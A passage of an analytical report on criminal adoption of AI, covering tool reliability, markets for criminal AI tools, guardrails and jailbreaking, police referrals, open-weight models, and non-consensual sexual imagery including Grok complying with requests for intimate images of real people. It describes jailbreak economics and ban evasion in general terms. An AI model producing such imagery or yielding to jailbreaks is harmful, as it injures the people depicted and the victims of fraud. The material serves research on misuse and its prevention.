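Others think that criminals take up new technology quickly. In July 2026, ThreatDown, which sells security products, described cybercrime as "being rebuilt around AI" in *Cybercrime in the age of AI* and said organisations had perhaps six months to prepare. It suggested that criminal markets could offer something like Claude Mythos Preview by the end of the year, but described the transition to AI as incomplete.

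People who hold this view often mention encrypted phones and cryptocurrency. Criminals adopted both, but at different speeds and for specific purposes.

EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug traffickers and other organised criminals, appeared around 2016. WhatsApp introduced end-to-end encryption for all its users the same year, so EncroChat's customers were not far ahead of the public in using encryption. They paid for a dedicated phone because a message that the police could read might send them to prison. Hughes and colleagues point out that specialist suppliers develop such services, generally by adapting existing technology, and established crime groups buy them. A trafficker therefore only had to buy a phone and could leave the rest of the business unchanged.

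Some criminals adopted Bitcoin quickly. It began operating in January 2009, and the online drug market Silk Road, which opened in 2011, used it to let strangers pay each other without a bank. Ransomware gangs didn't build a major business on it until the late 2010s. Extortionists already knew how to lock a victim's files, but they had no easy way to collect large payments from abroad that a bank couldn't block or reverse.

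Criminals adopted both technologies because they solved problems that had been limiting profits or putting people in prison. They had much less reason to adopt technologies that only improved a step they could already do cheaply. Lists of the technologies criminals used successfully leave out the ones they ignored, such as adversarial examples, and so make criminals look more eager to adopt new technology than they are.

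The same distinction applies among uses of AI. Polishing emails adds little for a gang that already has more victims than it can handle, but a model that can hold hundreds of conversations at once replaces the most expensive part of some scams. That would help explain why certain scammers adopted AI quickly.

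## Unreliable output, untrusted sellers and the skill to catch errors

Reliability matters more to an offender than to someone testing a model, because the tester can discard a failed run and start again. A model that can hold hundreds of conversations at once is little use to a scammer if its replies keep revealing the scam. A failed intrusion can alert the victim, who then fixes the vulnerability, and it can leave evidence for investigators. The offender also loses whatever they paid for the access and the tool, and can't go to court for a refund.

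Forum members openly worry that AI output is unreliable. In the threads that Hughes and colleagues read, some people wouldn't use AI-written attack code until they had tested it at length, and one admitted in late 2025 to being "a bit hesitant to deploy this in production". A few sellers used AI's poor reputation to promote their own work. Dupont and colleagues quote one on the vetted forum XSS who assured buyers that a program for relaying internet traffic was not AI-generated.

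### How errors add up

Suppose a crime has ten steps and an AI tool gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps fail independently and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. Over 32 steps, the length of the simulated corporate attack described earlier, the chance of success falls to 3% at 90% reliability and 72% at 99%.

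A model with a 90% chance of completing each step of a ten-step job has about a 35% chance of completing the whole job. A tester who runs the job five times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success, and can then report that the model is capable of the crime. But an offender may get only one try at each victim, so the same model may not be worth using. In an invented example, an offender pays a specialist $2,000 for access to a company's network, receives $5,000 if the job succeeds and loses the access if it fails. At 90% per step, the offender loses about $260 per job on average. At 99%, they make a profit of about $2,520.

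The offender breaks even at a success rate of 40%, which requires about 91.2% reliability per step. An improvement of little more than one percentage point, which would hardly show up in a test of single steps, can therefore make an unprofitable tool profitable. Reliability matters much less for cheap crimes that an offender can repeat. A failed phishing email costs the sender a few cents, and the sender can try many other people.

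### The market for criminal AI tools

Offenders can also buy *criminal AI tools*, products that sellers advertise as unrestricted AI. Dupont and colleagues found 27 of these tools. WormGPT came up in 13 threads, FraudGPT in 9, DarkGPT in 8 and the others in at most three each. ChatGPT, which anyone can use legally, came up in 32.

Many of these products are somebody else's model under a new name. *Malla* (2024) describes how sellers put their own interface on a mainstream company's model or an uncensored open-weight one and charge for access. According to Hughes and colleagues, that research used data from 2023 and covered 212 services, which ran on only eight underlying systems. A buyer comparing two brands could therefore easily have been comparing the same product.

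*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that a search of three forums found 32 listings involving uncensored models. Of these, 62.5% promoted applications such as WormGPT, which was advertised as running on GPT-J-6B, a small open-weight model from 2021. In the other listings, people with some expertise explained how to set up such a model at home instead of paying for one. The people best able to judge the commercial products apparently had less need than others to buy them.

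Hughes and colleagues quote people who claimed to be the developers of one much-publicised tool. These people withdrew the tool, said that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and complained that the press had made it sound much more dangerous than it was.

WormGPT's creator shut down the original product in August 2023, but the name is still in use. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that today's versions share no code with the original and are often simple interfaces to commercial models. It describes many of the smaller brands as a "scam-of-the-month". Entry-level memberships start at a few dozen dollars, while more professional systems can cost thousands.

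Rapid7 sells security products, as do the companies that portray the market as more impressive. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes criminals selling and using AI tools with growing sophistication and "commercial maturity". Rapid7 agrees that demand is real and that some of the services are useful. The two companies disagree mainly about how much of what is sold works, and advertisements can't settle that. Sophos' *AI in the underground* (June 2026) collects many such advertisements but does not validate the sellers' claims. In one, a seller promoted an update to Cobalt Strike, an established hacking tool, by saying it could connect to Claude. Sophos thought this mostly added convenience and a fashionable label.

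### When buyers can't judge quality

The economist George Akerlof explained in a paper on used cars how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose that AI tools are worth between $0 and $100 to their sellers, evenly spread, and that buyers would value each tool 50% more than its seller does. If buyers could see the quality, every tool would sell. But if they can't, a price of $80 attracts only sellers whose tools are worth $80 or less to them. Those tools are worth $40 on average to sellers and $60 to buyers, so nobody pays $80. If the price drops to $60, the sellers with better tools leave, the average value to sellers falls to $30, and buyers will pay only $45. The same thing happens at any price, so nothing sells.

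In 2009 Herley and Florêncio, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, applied this to the chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers and phishing kits. Buyers there couldn't check the goods or get a refund, and a seller with a bad name could simply choose a new one. Cheats, known as *rippers*, took the money and delivered nothing. Herley and Florêncio compare their effect to a tax on every trade. If a fraction *f* of sellers are cheats and a tool costs *P*, buyers pay an average of

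*P* / (1 − *f*)

for each tool that they actually receive. If half the sellers are cheats, a $100 tool really costs $200.

The tax could be very high. In Herley and Florêncio's example, a stolen card number sells for $3.50, a good one brings in $35, and buyers want to double their money. Buyers then need an average of $7 per card, so only one card in five is good and cheats sell the other 80%. The example uses assumed figures, and none of the studies they reviewed had recorded a completed sale.

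People can avoid the tax by sticking with partners who have delivered before. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected honest sellers and established gangs to trade among themselves, leaving the open market to newcomers and the people who cheat them. The open market for criminal AI tools looks much like this. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes short-lived services and disputes over quality. Experienced forum members tell newcomers which brands to avoid. On this theory, criminals could be trading better tools in private even if the selection on open forums is poor.

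A buyer can test an AI tool more easily than a stolen card number, but a few minutes of chatting won't show whether the tool will still work next month or whether the seller is keeping a copy of everything typed into it. Phishing kits on the old channels sometimes contained hidden code that sent the stolen passwords to the kit's author. In a June 2025 thread collected by Dupont and colleagues, a member of Exploit.in similarly suspected that the seller of an AI tool for phoning victims could secretly receive the passwords while the buyer did all the work. Some members also feared that the police might be running such services.

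Parts of the 2009 argument apply less well now. Forum members can use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers, and some forums have arbitrators. Sophos found that buyers had taken complaints about the seller of one AI tool to arbitration, and all of them were apparently resolved. These arrangements help when a seller delivers nothing, but they probably help less when a tool works for a week and then stops. Herley and Florêncio also wondered why anybody would sell a stolen account worth $2,000 for 50 cents. A low price is weaker evidence of fraud for a chatbot than it was for card numbers, because the seller can rent the same chatbot to thousands of people, while a thief can empty an account only once.

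Buyers can check a mainstream AI account much more easily than a criminal AI tool, because they can log in and use a model whose quality they already know. This may be one reason reselling such accounts became a more active trade than selling criminal AI tools. One seller on Exploit.in asked $80 for an account with a Google subscription that cost $250 a month. But from January 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams in this trade as well, generally offers of Claude access that didn't exist.

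### Who can catch the errors

Someone with access to a good model still has to notice when it is wrong. Most forum members who reported success with AI coding could already program. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI saved skilled people time but did little to help beginners get started, and that beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts. One member explained that without a basic knowledge of code, you can't tell which part broke and will struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it. Earlier users of a ready-made script have probably already found its worst errors.

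Catching errors can matter as much as having a better tool. Suppose again that a tool gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time. This time, the operator notices some of the errors before they do any damage and can try that step once more. If the operator catches a share *e* of the errors, the reliability of each step rises from 0.9 to

0.9 + 0.1 × *e* × 0.9

| Errors the operator catches | Reliability per step | Success over ten steps |
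|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| A quarter | 92.3% | 45% |
| Half | 94.5% | 57% |
| Three quarters | 96.8% | 72% |
| All | 99% | 90% |

An expert who catches every error does as well with this tool as a complete novice would with one that is 99% reliable. In practice, the expert's advantage would be smaller at steps where an error immediately alerts the victim, because nobody can retry them.

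The evidence for the skill finding comes from what people wrote about themselves. Nobody gave novices and experts the same criminal task and compared the results. Experienced coders also have a motive to insist that their experience still matters. One of them, in a thread collected by Dupont and colleagues, argued that good malware needs advanced knowledge and then added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here". Skilled people may also misjudge how much AI helps them. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker, Rush and colleagues in which software developers expected the AI tools of early 2025 to speed them up but took 19% longer when they used them.

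The finding is also mostly about code. A beginner can't tell by looking whether a program will work, but anyone can judge whether a scam email in their own language sounds right. That would fit the NCSC's prediction that AI would help novices with deception. Scammers lose this advantage when they write in a language they can't read, because they have to trust the translation.

AI coding became routine on the forums in the first half of 2026, but Hughes and colleagues still found a "wealth of complaints" from newcomers who couldn't get anything useful out of the tools. Complaints about *technical debt* also became much more common. This is the trouble that comes later from code its owner got working but doesn't understand well enough to repair or extend. One member had warned in late 2025 that such code was a "ticking time bomb". A beginner may get a phishing site running in an afternoon but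 be unable to fix it a month later.

Forum members in general, not just newcomers, complained about finished projects that made no money. Hughes and colleagues describe AI coding in this period as a new baseline rather than a way to multiply profits.

Beginners can hire someone with the skill instead of acquiring it themselves. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers on underground forums to hire or work with AI specialists, some from people who regularly recruit programmers and fraudsters. A year earlier, a member of Dread was offering to pay $120 an hour for advice on AI models and help setting them up. Cybercrime-as-a-service grew out of a similar trade in help, and AI services for criminals could develop the same way. One expert who catches errors for a hundred customers would remove much of this friction, at least for those who can find an expert they trust.

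### Learning from peers

Beginners have usually learned cybercrime from other people. Dupont and colleagues summarise the social learning theory of the criminologists Edwin Sutherland and Ronald Akers. According to the theory, people become more likely to offend when they spend time with others who offend and approve of offending, and when they expect more reward than punishment. They also imitate what they see others do. Dupont and colleagues think the theory explains well why people get involved in crime, but works less well for crimes whose methods keep changing.

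Much of the talk about criminal AI tools is social. Hughes and colleagues found that long discussions of the tools contained little practical advice. People asked for free access, speculated about the future and posted chats in which the tool discussed illegal activity, usually in very general terms. Hughes and colleagues compare this to other ways newcomers act like hackers, such as buying hacking gear they hardly need. They argue that it helps hold the community together but has little to do with committing crimes. These threads should therefore not be counted as signs of adoption.

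AI may also be making the forums worse places to learn. Members complain about chatbot-written posts, and 4.8% of the conversations in Dupont and colleagues' sample focused on a decline in the quality of information. One forum owner who added AI features was told that nobody had asked for "AI garbage". If experienced members leave, newcomers lose the people who could catch their mistakes.

Some hackers resist AI out of pride in their skill. Hackers have long looked down on *script kiddies*, beginners who run other people's tools without understanding them, and some also look down on anyone who codes with AI. When people posted their attempts to write malware with a chatbot, more experienced members often mocked them. One joked that if this was the future of malware, a security analyst could do a day's work in an hour. Others worried about losing their own skills. On the forum studied by Hughes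 and colleagues in 2025, a member who had tried several AI tools wrote that skills decline very quickly when AI writes the simple, repetitive code that used to keep them sharp.

Sophos found concern that AI would take work from people who write malware by hand. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports one user's warning that criminal products would get worse as developers handed their coding to AI.

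Pride probably doesn't delay adoption for long. Only 0.8% of the conversations in Dupont and colleagues' sample focused on flatly rejecting AI. In March 2025, members of Exploit.in, one of the most selective forums, asked for a section on AI, and the forum created one. One of the members had complained, "We are lagging behind, comrades". Some hackers also reconcile AI with their values by treating the ability to direct it as a skill in itself.

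By 2026 attitudes to AI differed sharply between communities. On coding forums, using AI was still controversial, and members claimed to recognise AI-written code by its style. On fraud forums, Hughes and colleagues found that people talked like small-time marketers, about customers, sales and advertising. They took little pride in craftsmanship, so they were less likely to object to AI on those grounds. If pride in skill does slow the adoption of AI, it should slow hackers more than fraudsters.

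### Better agents and careless attackers

Agents became much more reliable during 2026, but the forum evidence ends in July. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step corporate attack in 2 in 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 in 10. If the steps fail independently, these rates correspond to about 95% and 98% reliability per step, so a difference of three percentage points per step tripled the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra later succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the harder Zero Energy network. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, but that would be enough for many offenders.

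Agents that test their own ideas, as both Astra models did, can catch some of their own errors. This reduces the need for a skilled operator and could eventually make the skill finding obsolete. However, no defenders were watching Zero Energy, so a clumsy mistake that only delayed the agents there might have ended an attack on a real company.

Attackers were still making plenty of mistakes with AI in late 2026. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports a talk given on 11 November by Selena Larson, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint. Larson said that "AI is only as good as its operator" and that her team frequently finds malware that doesn't run, or that does something completely different from what its code comments describe.

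Larson's main example was TA4903, a group that specialises in phishing and business email scams. It used to send sophisticated messages impersonating US government bodies. Since it started using AI, its emails often haven't matched their subject lines or attachments, and some have been blank. Its AI-built phishing websites are simple and look alike, which makes them easier to spot. The group was experienced, so skill evidently doesn't prevent these errors unless operators also check the output.

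The group may have made a sensible trade. Coker notes that AI has let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and a scammer can accept worse emails if each one takes much less effort. Larson's examples also probably overstate how often AI fails. Her company sees only the attacks it detects, and a blank email or a broken program is easy to detect and to blame on AI. If AI helped somebody write malware that worked perfectly, investigators might never find it, or might assume that a person wrote it.

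Larson also mentioned BlueMoon, a hacking tool that exploited flaws in the Chrome browser and Windows. She described it as AI-written, badly flawed and noisy enough for defenders to identify easily. Proofpoint's own September report, *Once in a BlueMoon*, is more cautious about the role of AI, citing several signs consistent with AI assistance but no proof of it. It also reports that four espionage groups were using the tool within days of when it first appeared on 28 August, and suggests that AI agents may be making such tools cheaper and easier to develop.

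The attackers were spies rather than ordinary criminals, and they had little time. The browser's developers had already published a fix that had not yet reached most users, so waiting for a more reliable tool would have meant missing the chance. In May 2026 Google had found a criminal exploit, also probably built with AI, for a previously unknown flaw (Help Net Security, *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, 2026). Commenting on a separate discovery of AI-assisted Android malware, Google's John Hultquist said that similar malware was still "mostly experimental". He expected attackers to look for something that worked at scale and then "lean into it".

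## Detection risk and guardrails

A tool that works can still be a poor choice for an offender if it leaves evidence. Every request to a commercial chatbot goes to the developer's computers, and the developer can keep it, read it and pass it to the police. Developers also train their models to refuse criminal requests, so an offender who takes the risk of asking may still have to work harder to get an answer.

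### Records that a hosted model leaves

A *hosted* model runs on a company's computers. The company typically holds the conversations, the account's email address or phone number, login times and any payment details. A scammer's chat history could show planning, discarded drafts and other victims that may not appear in the messages to any one victim. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reports experts' warnings that such histories reveal thinking and intent with unprecedented clarity.

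A chat may still exist after a user deletes it. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve its chat logs, including ones that users had asked it to erase (Bradbury, 2026, *Your AI chats could be used in court*).

The AI company may also find the offender before the police do. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software scans conversations and behaviour for warning signs, and trained staff review what it flags. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones.

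Even harmless requests can expose an operation. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports that described a much wider set of covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a fake think tank with a website full of copied academic work. Both operations were political, but a fraudster who uses a chatbot to edit financial records runs a similar risk.

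However, offenders already leave records with other companies. Bradbury reports that from 2014 to 2024, Apple, Google and Meta handed over data on 3.16 million American accounts. Somebody who runs a scam through email and social media has already accepted much of this risk, so only the extra risk from using a chatbot counts against adopting it.

### What forum members say about the risk

Experienced forum members know about the monitoring. Dupont and colleagues found a consensus on the forums that OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating with the police, as well as warnings that no online model is truly private. In April 2025, a member of XSS advised others to treat every new chat as if an investigator had summoned them to the police station.

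But such fears made up only 3.2% of the coded themes in the sample. Dupont and colleagues' theme percentages are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests about 250 coded items, so 3.2% would be about eight. Jailbreaking came up four times as often, at 12.8%.

The warnings also mostly concerned how to use chatbots, not whether to use them. The XSS member wanted people to leave confidential information out of their questions, which assumed they would keep using chatbots. Forum members also took up Claude in large numbers in early 2026, even though they had believed its developer was one of two companies helping the police. Fear of detection may therefore affect what offenders type into a hosted model more than whether they use one, and the evidence that it has delayed adoption is weak.

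### Bans, referrals and prosecutions

The risk to an offender depends heavily on the crime. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* with the number of police referrals the company disclosed on 30 October 2026.

| Type of report or request | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such cases | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |
| Government requests for account data without content | January–June 2026 | 620 |
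| Government requests for content | January–June 2026 | 146 |
| Emergency government requests | January–June 2026 | 28 |
| OpenAI's referrals to police | July–September 2026 | More than 200 |

OpenAI sent NCMEC about 700 reports a day, so anyone who uses its products to exploit children runs a real risk of being reported. Fraudsters have much less reason to worry. OpenAI's stated test for contacting the police on its own initiative is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which a romance scam would rarely meet, and its policy deals mainly with violence. Some of the government requests may concern fraud or hacking, but in those cases the authorities usually already have a suspect.

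The referral figure is hard to interpret. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not break it down by country, say how many referrals led to arrests or compare it with any earlier quarter. One of the two cases OpenAI cited involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received his questions but not ChatGPT's replies.

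Many users lose their accounts without any contact with the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian community that had suffered a violent attack, for not alerting the police when the company banned an account in June 2025. OpenAI has also banned accounts linked to romance scammers, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously the work of non-native speakers.

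A ban alone may do little more than inconvenience offenders, who can buy a resold account. Hughes and colleagues also found forum members asking for help evading bans, as they had long done for social media. Resold access to models played a part in the attacks of late 2026.

Prosecutions that rely on chat records are still rare but seem to be increasing. Bradbury summarises a *Washington Post* investigation that found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years, some of them civil. OpenAI disclosed the content of more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, which implies about 20 in late 2024. Any offenders who avoided ChatGPT then for fear that OpenAI would hand over their chats were probably overestimating the risk, though fear can delay adoption just as effectively when it is mistaken.

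In some of these cases, people confided in a chatbot rather than using one to commit a crime. A university student asked ChatGPT whether anyone might work out that he had damaged 17 cars, then handed his phone to the police. A New York court ordered Bradley Heppner, who was facing securities fraud charges, to hand over legal defence notes he had drafted with Claude (Arshad, *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court*, 2026). In a Sydney case that is closer to criminal uplift, police allege that a chatbot helped a man write code for a breach of court data and gave him "coaching" (Information Age, *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach*, 2026).

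Chat records that police obtain after identifying a suspect make a conviction more likely, but they don't help to find the suspect. Certainty of capture seems to deter offenders more than severity of punishment, so a referral from an AI company that leads police to someone they didn't know about should deter more than records obtained later. For profit-driven crime, there is little public evidence that referrals often lead police to new suspects.

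### Guardrails as a cost

Guardrails can delay adoption even if nobody is arrested. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had some early success with jailbreaks but were widely frustrated after late 2024. Working methods became harder to find, and most lasted a few days or a week. Members were still trying in the first half of 2026, but their attempts had become more elaborate, apparently because developers' countermeasures were working fairly well.

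Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails are useful even when people can beat them. They compare guardrails to crackdowns on cybercrime in which the police close one service and another soon appears. These crackdowns make crime more expensive and limit its growth, even though they can look futile.

Suppose, for example, that a model adds $50 a day to a scammer's income while a jailbreak works, and that finding or buying a new jailbreak costs $200 in money and time. The scammer nets $1,300 from a jailbreak that lasts 30 days and $150 from one that lasts a week, breaks even at four days, and loses $50 if it lasts only three. A developer who shortens the life of a jailbreak from a week to three days would therefore make the tool unprofitable, even though the scammer could still use it.

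If a supplier does the work instead, it could spread the $200 among 100 customers at $2 each. Guardrails therefore probably hold back individuals more than cybercrime-as-a-service, although developers can more easily notice a jailbreak that many people use. Hughes and colleagues make their claim mainly about novices and accept that guardrails can't stop motivated attackers.

The forum evidence for guardrails as a friction is stronger than the evidence for fear of the police, because members describe failed attempts. But anyone with a working jailbreak has reason to keep quiet, since publicity would help the developer fix it. They may also be able to sell it legally. In a May 2025 thread collected by Dupont and colleagues, a member of Exploit.in offered to pay for help jailbreaking Claude. Another member replied that Claude was difficult to jailbreak and that its developers had offered $15,000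 to $20,000 for a jailbreak.

Guardrails also do little to stop requests that look innocent. Most coding that forum members do with AI is ordinary programming, which needs no jailbreak.

### Reading guardrails from prices

Complaints are a poor measure of how strong guardrails are. If people pay others for something that mainstream models refuse to do, Hughes and colleagues propose tracking the price over time instead. A rising price would suggest that guardrails were getting harder to bypass.

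Hughes and colleagues give the example of the 2023 price list of the seller of AI-made nude images, which ran from $1 for one picture to $75 for 90. The existence of such a service suggests that most customers couldn't easily make the images themselves. But a single price list can't show a trend, and Hughes and colleagues don't compare it with later prices.

Even a long series of prices would be hard to interpret. The price of an image could fall because computing became cheaper or more sellers entered the market, even if guardrails stayed the same. An advertised price also doesn't prove that a sale took place, and some sellers are scammers.

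A bigger problem is that the price depends on the cheapest way to get the result, which may not involve the model researchers want to assess. The seller in the example claimed to have built the AI with three partners. If so, the price reflected the cost of running their own system and could have stayed at $1 no matter how much OpenAI or Google improved their guardrails.

The measure also fails at both extremes. Nobody could offer the service if guardrails were perfect and there were no other models, and nobody would need to buy it if there were no guardrails. In early 2026, X's image generator, Grok, let ordinary users make sexualised images of real people with very few restrictions. A paid service that closed then would have closed because guardrails had become weaker, not stronger.

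Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing the price of ordinary access to a model with the price of jailbroken access to the same model on the same day. If they confirmed that the jailbreak worked, the difference would be a much better estimate of what that model's guardrails cost an offender.

### The trade-off with open-weight models

An offender can avoid the monitoring and the guardrails by running an open-weight model at home. Forum members valued these models mainly for their privacy and lack of restrictions, and Dupont and colleagues think the low price mattered less. DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model with a reputation for refusing fewer requests, came up in 17 of the 61 threads about legal AI products, second only to ChatGPT. But anyone who uses DeepSeek through its developer's website still sends their requests to a company.

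In 2025, people who ran a model on their own computer for privacy had to accept much lower quality. In June, a member of XSS wrote that a home computer would never give even 1% of the speed, power and depth of a commercial model. When someone on Dread asked how long it would take to train a malware-writing model on one high-end graphics card, another member estimated months to years. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that forum members considered offline models slow, demanding to run and much less useful. Members did share well-established jailbreaks for these models, which keep working because the developer can't update a copy on somebody else's computer.

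Renting a bigger computer solves only part of the problem. One Dread member building an AI system to deceive people by phone rented a server with 256 gigabytes of memory and still asked how to speed up the system's replies. Renting a server also leaves account and payment records with another company, even if that company doesn't read the conversations.

Running a model at home hides an offender's chats from the developer, but not necessarily from the police. The student who damaged the cars gave the police his phone, and a seized computer can contain chats with a local model just as a phone can contain chats with ChatGPT.

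The complaints about quality are now well over a year old. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are some months behind the leading commercial ones, so an offender can probably download something better than the commercial models that forum members admired in mid-2025. The largest open-weight models still need far more computing power than most people have at home, so cost and speed remain obstacles to using the best ones. How offenders now weigh these factors is unclear. Up to July 2026, Hughes and colleagues reported a rush to Claude and no comparable rush to offline models.

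For simple crimes, relying on a weaker open-weight model may never have been much of a handicap. Open-weight models wrote the cheap personalised emails in the German phishing trial, and a small one did best on the innocently worded questions in the UK fraud tests. A weaker model is a much bigger handicap in a long intrusion, where errors add up.

### Whether guardrails only move offenders elsewhere

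If offenders can switch to DeepSeek or a model at home, guardrails on ChatGPT and Claude might seem pointless. But switching reduces harm if the second choice is worse, or if some people don't bother to switch. Suppose that a share *m* of the offenders whom a guardrail stops move to another model, and that they do a fraction *r* of the added harm they would have done with the first. The guardrail then prevents

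1 − *m* × *r*

of the added harm. If 60% move to a model that is half as useful, it prevents 70%. If 90% move to one that is nine-tenths as useful, it prevents only 19%. Better open-weight models raise *r*, so the same guardrail on a commercial model will prevent less harm over time, even if it works as well as ever. The formula may also flatter guardrails, because the offenders most likely to switch are probably the skilled ones, who do more damage than average.

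However, offenders don't always choose the model with the weakest guardrails. Forum members often described Claude as especially resistant to jailbreaks, yet they took it up in large numbers in 2026. They used it mostly for generic coding, which its guardrails allow. An offender could do this work on the best commercial model and keep the incriminating steps for a weaker private one. Guardrails would then move some tasks to the weaker model, but the offender would still get much of the benefit of the better one.

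Switching to another model also affects what the police can see. Hughes and colleagues describe commercial chatbots as a place where the police could monitor offenders. Strict guardrails and well-publicised referrals to the police may drive more careful offenders to models that nobody monitors, and developers would then catch mainly the careless ones.

None of this shows how many offenders switch, because measuring that would require following the same people after a refusal or a ban. A developer can recognise some banned users who return but can't see those who go to a competitor. Dupont and colleagues recommend that developers share intelligence about misuse with one another, which could reveal some of these moves, but not switches to models that offenders run on their own computers.

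## Crimes where take-up was quick

Adoption frictions barely slowed some crimes. The clearest case is making sexual images of real people without their consent. Romance and investment scammers also took up AI quickly, as did people who run bot accounts, though figures on the bots are scarce. The evidence on voice and video impersonation is more mixed.

### Sexual images of real people

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) explain in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that early face-swapping software took so much expertise that only a few people could make these images. Later methods were easier but needed about 20 clear photographs of the target, which made celebrities the easiest targets. One photograph is now enough, and some services charge as little as six cents an image.

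Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from a request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, over 41 days in early 2026. The target was not a celebrity in 55.8% of them, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. This comparison probably exaggerates the shift, because the earlier research focused on sites such as MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrity targets. The software that classified the targets was also only 88% accurate on a test set of 100 images.

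Requests are better evidence of what people want. Of the 16,876 requests on the board, 74.75% were for images of people who weren't celebrities. Some of these targets may have been strangers to the requester, but others clearly weren't. Some of the people making the images wanted to know the target's name and relationship to the requester.

Most requests went unanswered. Cui and colleagues found a matching image for 22.6% of them, while *It Takes a Forum* (2026), another study of 4chan, counted replies to only 62 of 17,702 requests (0.4%). Cui and colleagues counted a request as answered if the target's face appeared in any AI-made sexual image in the same thread, which may explain part of the gap. By either count, many people wanted images that they couldn't make, or didn't know how to make, themselves.

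### The Grok episode

At the end of 2025, X gave such people an easy way to make them. Its chatbot, Grok, could now edit photographs, and anyone could ask it to do so in a public reply. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how this shortened the crime script. Previously an offender had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and post it somewhere else, whereas on X a single request did all of this.

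Use rose sharply after 31 December, when X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, and estimates that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that there were just over three million sexualised images of men, women or children, including more than 23,000 of children.

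Both estimates count images by their content, and neither establishes how many of the people shown had consented. The Center included images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, and some users may have been editing pictures of themselves. Even so, both numbers are far larger than the 43,000 videos that MrDeepFakes hosted at its peak in 2023.

X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it said it would stop Grok's public account from showing real people in revealing clothing. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

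The restrictions on X didn't stop the abuse there either. Fontana and colleagues sampled public conversations from 19 February to 27 March and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of these, or 3.05%, the user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves. Both figures are far below the January estimates of 41% and 65%, but those included every sexualised image, whatever the user had asked for. By March, a small group of 170 repeat users was making 56.2% of the abusive requests.

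The January surge is strong evidence that the skill and effort required had been holding people back. It doesn't isolate their effect, because the feature was also free at first and the platform's owner was promoting it. Many users were probably joining in a craze and would never have posted a request on 4chan.

Fear of getting caught seems to have had little effect. People made their requests to Grok in public. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) reports that posts on 4chan's request board rose after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, but MrDeepFakes closed at about the same time, so some of the extra posts may have come from its former users.

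*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) points out that the Act makes it a federal crime to distribute such images of adults but not to create or possess them. England and Wales have criminalised creating them as well. The same paper cites an estimate that websites for "nudifying" photographs draw over 40 million unique visitors a month, though many of those visitors may never make an image.

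### Romance and investment scams

Romance and investment scammers have to keep up conversations with victims for weeks, in the victim's language, so the size of their staff used to limit how many people they could deceive at once. AI can draft and translate the replies. It also fitted easily into existing practice, since the romance scammers Hughes and colleagues studied had long relied on packs of ready-made pictures and messages.

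Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, estimated that cryptocurrency scams of all kinds took $17 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*. The estimate is a projection that assumes investigators will identify more of the scammers' wallets. Chainalysis also compared scam operations that had paid AI vendors in cryptocurrency with those that had no visible link to such vendors.

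| Chainalysis's measure | Linked to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
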